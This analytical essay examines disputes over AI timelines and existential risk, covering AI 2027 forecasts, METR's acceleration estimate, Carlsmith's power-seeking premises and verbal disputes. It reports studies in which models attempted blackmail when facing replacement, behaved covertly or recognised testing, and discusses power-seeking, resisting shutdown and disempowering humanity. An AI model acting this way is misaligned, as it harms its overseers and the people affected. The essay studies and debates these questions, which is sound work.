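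The authors had expected AI to still be incapable of such things in early 2029, more than two years later. They could reply that mathematics is not science, or that a system is not independent if people choose its problems. Either reply would make this a question of definition rather than fact, and the joint article defines neither word. On an ordinary reading, both camps underestimated how fast AI would advance.

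The prediction about research speed is also in doubt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in the late summer and fall of 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

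In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as capabilities advancing, plausibly because of automation, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. The joint article predicted nothing dramatic before strong AGI.

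The headline estimate is less certain than it appears. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Some acceleration looks likely, but outsiders cannot check its size.

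Nobody can yet grade the predictions about booking flights or about employment in 2029. The claim that AI will be "at least as big a deal as the internet" is too vague to grade at all, which the people who made it partly conceded when they called it challenging to formalize.

### The *AI 2027* authors shorten their forecasts

The authors of *AI 2027* have published regular updates, which makes it possible to follow their expectations in some detail.

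| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
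| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors of the update: likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author |

The last milestone is close to strong AGI, so the forecasts moved several years later and then earlier again by most of that amount or more. The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

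These changes were based partly on how the scenario's predictions had held up. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. Some predictions were clearly wrong. The Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had not moved.

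The August update also shows how the group arrives at a date. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so that *u* − 1 is the part of the speedup AI has added. The simplest version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate until *u* reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(*u* at the milestone − 1) / (*u* now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 now, a speedup of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date becomes November 2027. With the 5-month doubling time and a present speedup of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, it becomes spring 2030.

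The group's full model is far more elaborate, and two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took some reassurance from this, but the agreement deserves limited weight because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Earlier in the year, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had warned that one assumption in the group's model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That assumption is whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle is easier than the last.

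METR's assessment of Anthropic then undermined the August forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. (One way to credit AI with 80% of a doubling is to raise 2 to the power 0.8, which gives 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. In August, measures of AI's contribution to research had been far behind the scenario, but the new estimate put them five months ahead of it.

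To their credit, Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment is the biggest single source of their new forecasts and that their explanations of why their model was wrong are only preliminary. But a forecast that moves by more than a year in response to one heavily redacted document could move back just as quickly.

Other people shortened their timelines too. Mowshowitz (2026) collects several of these reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many skeptics remain.

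### Narayanan and Kapoor keep their framework

Narayanan and Kapoor have not published comparable dates. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called their framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He repeated his broader argument in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

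In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study AI's progress and the bottlenecks that limit its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

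The autumn's mathematical results fit this distinction fairly easily. A proof that a computer can check is about as verifiable as a result can be, so Kapoor and colleagues can accept that AI solves famous problems and still deny that it can run a research program. The distinction is reasonable, and they are testing it with repeated experiments. But it is also a partial concession, because the joint article made no exception for verifiable discoveries.

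### Why more data may not settle it

CSET's own account of the July 2025 workshop appeared in January 2026. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. Members of the two groups easily talked past each other, because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The authors describe four:

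- *Explosion.* AI takes over a growing share of research. The boost to productivity is perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, and each bottleneck soon gives way.
- *Fizzle.* AI takes over a growing share here too, but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law.* AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole research programs. The activities that remain set the overall pace.
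- *Expanding pie.* As AI takes over old tasks, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may move very fast, but people stay central to it.

Amdahl's law comes from computer science and has a simple formula. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the work as a whole would go only five times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

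The METR figure is consistent with both pictures. According to the formula, AI can speed up the whole by a factor of 1.7 by making only about 41% of the work instantaneous, or by making a somewhat larger share fast. Someone who believes in Amdahl's law can therefore accept the 1.7 and still expect the acceleration to flatten out, while someone who believes in the explosion can see it as an early point on a steep curve. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which somewhat favors the second reading. But as Toner and colleagues had already warned, when nobody has met a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one has not yet begun to matter.

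Each group can also explain away evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To people expecting slow progress, this suggested limited general intelligence. People expecting fast progress could blame clumsy software and predict a sudden improvement once engineers fixed it. They might also point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Their opponents can answer that these tasks are the easiest to specify and grade, and that finishing them quickly means AI will sooner reach harder tasks, where progress will stall.

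Participants also disagreed about whether AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought this was self-evident, while others thought AI would need costly new data for every field. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to two questions. One is how much data a system needs to learn a new task, known as sample efficiency. The other is how much a field depends on experiments that people must do one after another, using the results of each to design the next. If AI learns from few examples and can practice in simulation, automated research could soon affect everything else. Otherwise there will be a lag, during which governments and others might have time to respond.

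The workshop participants still wanted better data, and Toner and colleagues list indicators to collect. They marked some as especially valuable and some as especially easy to gather. The table shows a selection of these indicators and how each group might interpret them. The interpretations are this report's own, based on the two examples above.

| Indicator | Reading if one expects acceleration | Reading if one expects a plateau |
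|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete (valuable and easy) | The trend will soon reach the months-long projects that research needs. | Test tasks are unusually tidy, so the trend is a poor guide to research. |
| Success at messy tasks with vague goals (valuable) | Failures come from poor tools, which companies will improve. | Failures show where the bottleneck is. |
| Measured pace of AI progress (valuable and easy) | A faster pace means the loop has started. | AI is clearing the easy part of the work. |
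| Size and difficulty of the work companies delegate to AI (valuable) | AI is moving up from engineering to research. | People still set the direction and judge the results. |
| Impressions of researchers at AI companies (valuable and easy) | Insiders notice changes first. | Insiders overestimate how much AI helps them. |
| New kinds of work for human researchers | AI will absorb this work too. | The pie is expanding. |

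The indicator in the last row is the most promising, although Toner and colleagues gave it neither mark. The others mostly track how much AI can do, but this one bears directly on which picture is right, because people keep finding new work under the expanding pie and run out of it under the explosion. It would still take years of records to tell a lasting pattern from a temporary one.

Benchmarks have a related weakness. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, so evidence about those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next, but this helps only if the upper rungs are not much farther apart than the lower ones.

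### Which parts are disputes of fact

Some of the dispute is now over predictions with dates. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and people should be able to tell by January 2028 whether it did. They no longer confidently hold the joint article's view that strong AGI is unlikely before 2029. So the near-term disagreement that the workshop could not find may exist after all.

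This is not yet a proper stasis, however. Kapoor and colleagues have shown that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, but someone could accept that and still believe they will be able to in a year. For a direct contradiction, Kapoor and colleagues would have to put a probability on the same milestone by the same date. The closest claim on record is Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. That prediction is false if AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If AI does not, the result will count less against *AI 2027*, which gave that outcome a chance of between 35% and 65%.

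The rest of the dispute is over which causal model to apply. The two sides disagree about whether automated research speeds up further research enough to keep progress accelerating, and whether new capabilities in the laboratory quickly lead to change outside it. Both are questions of fact, but unlike with a dated prediction, each side interprets new observations through its own model. Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they thought a middle ground with *AI 2027* was hard to find, and remarked that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

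By the dependency test, the *AI 2027* forecast depends on the research loop compounding, because without it most of the predicted speed disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about the loop and still maintain that hospitals, courts and factories will change slowly. But in a passage quoted in the joint article, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

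Both camps would therefore treat runaway self-improvement as strong evidence for *AI 2027*. The drawback of settling the dispute this way is that the evidence would arrive together with the thing the worriers want to prevent. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI systems need less data to learn unfamiliar tasks as research becomes more automated, which could be done earlier. A clear answer would help show how much time the rest of the world would have if the self-improvement loop compounded, though not whether it does.

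## Disagreement about fact: whether very capable AI would be catastrophic

Many skeptics accept that AI may become very capable and still put the chance of catastrophe near zero. They must think the argument for catastrophe fails at some later step, but their P(doom) doesn't show which one. To find it, an analyst can split the argument into steps and ask both sides for the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones have come true. The main point of disagreement is probably the step where the skeptic's answer is furthest below the worrier's.

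The supposition that very capable AI has been built needs repeating at every step. Otherwise, someone may say that AI will never disempower humanity only because they doubt that anyone will build such a system, without having considered what it would do.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out a chain of premises that superforecasters, philosophers and AI researchers have since assessed one by one. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system could be bad at many other things, so it need not be strong AGI.

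Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is for 2070 and supposes that the earlier premises are true:

1. *Timelines* (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. *Incentives* (80%): people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%): it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
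4. *High-impact failures* (65%): some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. *Disempowerment* (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe* (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying Carlsmith's six original probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who accepts the timelines premise can leave out its 65%, and multiplying the other five original figures then gives about 8%.

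The alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that look safe enough to deploy. It can be false even if perfect alignment is unachievable, as long as dangerous systems also look too dangerous to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system successfully deceived its testers.

On disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of humans losing control. To take control, a system would need computing power, money, and people or machines to act for it, and it would have to get them while others, some with their own AI, tried to stop it. People might contain a series of worsening failures and tighten the rules after each one. But they might also fail, especially if capabilities rose quickly or if safe systems could not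 compete with risky ones.

### Survival stories and the skeptics who tell them

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers keep AI from becoming that powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
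- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy us.
- *Oversight:* some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Either plateau makes the first premise false, and alignment or oversight makes the second false. The three philosophers want to shift the burden of proof to skeptics, who would have to explain how humanity survives. One commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), notes that debates about AI risk usually start by assuming survival. Reversing that assumption would make skeptics say which survival story they accept, but it is not evidence of danger.

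Cappelen and colleagues use the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as their example for the technical plateau. Marcus argues that enlarging today's language models will not produce AGI. This is a temporary objection to Carlsmith's timelines, because somebody could invent a better method, and Marcus could still accept every later premise of Carlsmith's argument.

The cultural plateau is hardly a skeptic's position, since Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to shut the field down, are hoping for it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will happen, because each developer gains from continuing while everyone shares the risk, but they think a serious accident might lead to a ban.

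LeCun's safeguard terms are an alignment story, as was Gowers's early argument that an AI without wants could not want to kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues agree that humanity could survive if AI were merely indifferent to it, but they argue that indifferent systems would still compete with people for resources and resist human control. They also argue that companies would keep building until they had systems that served the companies' own aims, which often conflict with other people's. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that Cappelen and colleagues have shown that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen and colleagues respond by defending three of their challenges, including the claim that AI will form goals that conflict with ours.

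The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the same part of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He contends that the argument needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defenses establishes it. For example, the calculation in Russell's coffee robot case gives the robot a reason to stop one person from switching it off, which falls far short of a reason to disempower humanity.

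LeCun's policing machines are an oversight story. Cappelen and colleagues object that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, and that small risks add up over the few thousand years they consider. Keeping the total risk under 5% for 2,000 years would require a constant yearly risk below about 1 in 39,000, while keeping it under 5% until 2070 would require a yearly risk below only about 1 in 860. A skeptic who trusts oversight could therefore accept their argument about the distant future and still reject Carlsmith's conclusion about this century.

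Some objections do not contradict any of the premises in Carlsmith's argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but unsubstantiated claims. A considerable proportion of the papers associated loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but Carlsmith's premises require only planning and an understanding of power, so someone can be sure that machines will never be conscious without rejecting any of them.

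### Dividing the gap between two people

Let one person's overall probability be *p* and another's *q*, and let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be their probabilities for premise *i*. If each total is the product of its steps, then ln(*p*/*q*) is the sum of the terms ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*). The share of the gap that comes from premise *i* is therefore

shareᵢ = ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) / ln(*p*/*q*)

The shares add up to 100%. A negative share means that the person with the lower total gave that premise the higher probability.

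The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith published their median estimates from May 2023 for comparison with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Thorstad's figures come from his review of the 2021 report, and Soares's come from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he calls them off the cuff. The percentages in brackets are rounded shares of each source's gap with Carlsmith.

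| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% (−6%) | 75% (−1%) | 85% (10%) |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% (−4%) | 20% (11%) | 100% (9%) |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% (−12%) | 0.1% (48%) | 90% (31%) |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% (30%) | 30% (6%) | 95% (15%) |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% (65%) | 0.5% (35%) | 95% (33%) |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% (27%) | 98% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
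| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 69% |

For example, the superforecasters' share for disempowerment is ln(0.40/0.05) / ln(0.0514/0.0021), or 2.08 / 3.20, which is 65%.

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that his first three premises would all hold: capable systems would exist, people would have strong incentives to use them, and safe ones would be much harder to build. They disagreed with him mainly about what would happen next, especially whether systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage could go on to take control from everyone.

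The sixth premise, catastrophe, also contributes 27% of the gap, but it is not really a forecast. Carlsmith considers it largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and he was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. If both sides' estimates leave it out and stop at permanent disempowerment, the fifth premise accounts for 89% of the remaining gap. Other people disagree with Carlsmith about the sixth premise almost as strongly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it 50%, partly because AI systems that escaped correction might turn out to have better values than humans.

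Thorstad's total is also far below Carlsmith's, but nearly half of the gap comes from alignment difficulty, to which he gave a probability of one in a thousand. Better evidence that AI systems seek power might change his estimate a great deal but would hardly change the superforecasters'. It would therefore be a mistake to give both the same rebuttal just because both are skeptics.

The formula is unreliable when two totals are close, because its denominator approaches zero. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and would later have said about 4%. Dividing up that gap would make trivial differences look enormous. The formula is also undefined if someone gives a premise a probability of zero.

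### What the multiplication hides

People's direct estimates do not always match the product of their answers on individual premises. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but when asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, they said 1%. Asked separately about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, supposing that AGI arrived by 2070, they gave 6%. Their answers on the individual premises imply only about 0.3% by 2070 if capable systems arrive. The later deadline and different wording probably explain part of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, since the estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty.

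Soares blames the multi-step format. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50%, an argument with *n* steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures. Soares's own total was 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be eaten by a shark while lightning strikes you. He also warned in his report that a short argument can hide its steps. Both points are fair, so a sensible check is to also ask for the overall probability directly, and to investigate if it differs much from the product.

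Soares also recommends writing survival as a chain. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out pretty easy, and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without one of the three. The same care is needed with Cappelen and colleagues' method, which multiplies the chances that each survival story fails. Four guesses of 50% give a 6.25% chance of destruction. If an optimist gives each story a 90% chance and a pessimist gives each 10%, their chances of destruction are 0.01% and 66%, a ratio of 6,561. (The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to survival, where the two differ only threefold.)

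Several premises can also depend on a common cause. If AI improves very suddenly, developers have less time to learn alignment, governments have less time to respond, and defenses against a rogue system are weaker. Two people who disagree only about how suddenly AI will improve could therefore differ on three premises, and their one disagreement would appear as three in the formula. When several premises have large shares, as in Soares's column, it is worth asking both people how they would judge those premises if they agreed about the likely common cause.

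Finally, Carlsmith's premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 30%, but put existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35% to 40%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a second path, in which AI takes over with the right objectives but later resists a necessary change of course. For instance, rapid growth might cause severe climate change, and the AI might refuse to slow down. One of Field's respondents thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". That person could reject Carlsmith's argument and still have a high P(doom).

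### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone will die. Because this claim is conditional, the book takes Carlsmith's timelines for granted. It also concerns a much more capable system than his premises require, so a reader could accept its conclusion about superintelligence and still think that the first systems to meet Carlsmith's standard would be containable.

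The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers grow a modern system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, without knowing what most of the numbers do. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it goals, but not necessarily the intended ones. The main analogy is to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants and produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no nutritional value. This part of the book supports the alignment difficulty premise.

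The rest of the argument supports the claims about high-impact failures and disempowerment. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the planet's resources and no reason to keep people alive, and it would win any conflict. Its makers could not learn by trial and error, because methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone would have to work the first time on a system that could.

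Critics have attacked the analogy between evolution and AI training, which is used to argue that alignment is difficult. When Soares made an earlier version of the analogy, Carlsmith replied that AI developers, unlike evolution, would be intelligently trying to prevent unwanted goals. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism in a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adding that an imperfectly aligned system need not want to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behavior in training does not reveal what a system wants. In the earlier exchange with Carlsmith, Soares said that making a system deeply deferential to people would require "a huge feat of mastery of AI internals". Uncertainty about what a system wants is a good reason to distrust behavioral tests, but it doesn't show that the goals behind good behavior are usually lethal.

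The claim that humanity gets only one try is an argument about disempowerment. Clara Collier objected in her Asterisk review *More Was Possible* (2025) that it depends on a sudden leap in capability, which Yudkowsky and Soares's book does little to defend. Carlsmith had likewise told Soares that the image of a "big red deploy button" was misleading, because developers would gather data from limited deployments all along. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system able to kill everyone. That is true, but gradual progress would still weaken the argument, because the more such a system resembles its predecessors, the more its makers can learn from them.

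Soares gave a more specific reply in his comments on Carlsmith. He thought large warning shots would be rare, because few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any that came, as he thought they would waste the lesson of COVID-19. Carlsmith disagreed, and expected research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but thought an AI was unlikely to fall in such a narrow range of ability.

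The two had found where they disagreed. Both accepted that a large enough warning could change what governments do, but they differed on whether one would arrive in time. Carlsmith said he was considering a different figure for disempowerment, because a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage might already be close to losing control.

Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument, from having a strange goal to seeking power over humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he challenges several formal results about power-seeking, including a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The book's informal case does not need that model, but it does need a reason to expect most strange goals to lead to a conflict people cannot survive.

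### Which premises have gained evidence

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the objectives people give them, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Since then, the rapid progress of AI has added support for the timelines premise, and companies' eagerness to sell systems that plan and act on their own has added support for the incentives premise.

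The evidence on alignment difficulty is mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of trials of one scenario, in which the model faced replacement and its goals conflicted with the company's. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the result shows that models can behave this way but doesn't show that such behavior is common. Still, it is evidence against the idea that ordinary safety training removes the behavior.

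On the other side, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that they had trained the model o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert misbehavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement. Both experiments therefore leave unclear how models behave when they believe they are not being observed.

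Carlsmith's premise compares safe systems with risky ones that people would be tempted to deploy, so it also matters how much a remedy reduces a system's usefulness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how much the difficulty of switching AI off adds to the case for existential risk, but it finds that technical solutions sometimes carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make a system much less useful. People might then choose a riskier, more useful system even if the solution worked perfectly.

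The break-ins by AI agents during security tests in 2026 added a little evidence for high-impact failures, though the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. Disempowerment has gained almost no evidence, since no experiment can safely test whether humanity would regain control from systems able to resist. Most alignment research bears on a premise that the superforecasters already found more likely than Carlsmith did. If the superforecasters became certain of the first three premises and changed nothing else, the product of their answers would rise only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

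## Disagreement about definition: what counts as a catastrophe, superintelligence or misalignment

Carlsmith was much more confident than the superforecasters in his last premise, that a permanent loss of human power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Both assumed that AI had already taken control, so they must have disagreed about how bad such a world would be or about what counts as an "existential catastrophe".

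Two people who disagree only about what a word means can easily mistake this for a disagreement about facts and go on collecting evidence that will never settle it. Others dismiss a real disagreement as a quarrel about words and stop arguing too early.

### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2011) borrows an example from William James in *Verbal Disputes*. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Both sides agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

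Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some term in it, and the dispute arises wholly from that. His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the contested term, together with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
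3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

The new sentence is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would also settle the original. This is stricter than the dependency test, which requires only that a speaker would change their mind if the other side were right. For example, without the word "murderer", people who disagree about whether a defendant is one will still disagree about whether he used the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about except how astronomers should use the word.

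When each side defines a word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two new ones. In a dispute about free will, freedom₁ could be the ability to do what one wants and freedom₂ the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. The parties can then say whether they disagree about either, for instance about which one moral responsibility requires.

The test can mislead when people have no other words for their disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement that they still had. Chalmers thinks this happens only with especially basic concepts. Many disputes are also only partly verbal, so people who discover that they use a word differently may still disagree about something else. And the result holds only for the people tested, because two people may disagree about a sentence only because they use its words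 differently, while another two disagree about the facts.

Sometimes the choice of word has consequences. In Quintilian's temple case, the prosecutor and the accused would agree about what happened if they couldn't use the word "sacrilege", but the punishment depends on whether that word applies. Chalmers gives "torture" as a political example, since what a community calls an act can greatly affect its attitude to the act.

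Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, explains that diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal seems important because the right response to such a dispute is to declare it over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* therefore treats this as a serious charge that needs strong proof, at least against philosophers, who usually choose their words carefully. People arguing about AI on podcasts and social media are often less careful, so the charge is more likely to be true of them, but it still needs testing.

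### "Superintelligence"

*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Narayanan and Kapoor later described superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". These are different objections. Nobody can forecast superintelligence if the idea is incoherent, but calling it impossible assumes the idea is clear enough to predict that it will never exist. A common definition, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task, seems coherent, so anyone who objects to it has to argue that such AI is impossible.

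In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor blame "slippery concepts" for clouding people's reasoning about advanced AI. They want to replace "intelligence" with capability and power. Roughly, capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change in the world. A chess program has superhuman capability at chess but almost no power.

At least two disagreements remain even without the word "superintelligence", and one is about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan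 and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because they regard human ability as a product of tools and training more than of biology.

"Human ability" therefore needs a definition too, since it could mean the ability of a person with no tools or of a trained team with simple software. Alexander's argument supports the claim that an AI could forecast better than the person with no tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor need not deny. They do deny that an AI could forecast much better than the trained team, and a forecasting tournament could test this.

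The word "simple" is essential because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, advances in AI can improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team could use any AI, no AI could beat it by much, and their prediction would be close to true by definition.

The other disagreement, which the newsletter essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* treats as the central one, is about power. According to the essay, worriers think that a more capable system is more powerful, or will inevitably become so, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is largely the same dispute as the one over Carlsmith's disempowerment premise, which accounted for most of the gap between him and the superforecasters. The argument over "superintelligence"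 is therefore partly about what the word means and partly about the factual question of whether more capable systems will be more powerful.

### "Normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor's own slogan, "AI is normal technology", causes similar confusion. *AI as Normal Technology* presents it as a description of current AI, a prediction about AI's foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The first two are claims of fact and the third is a claim about policy, so a critic who rejects the slogan may be rejecting only one of the three.

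"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" here doesn't mean minor or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

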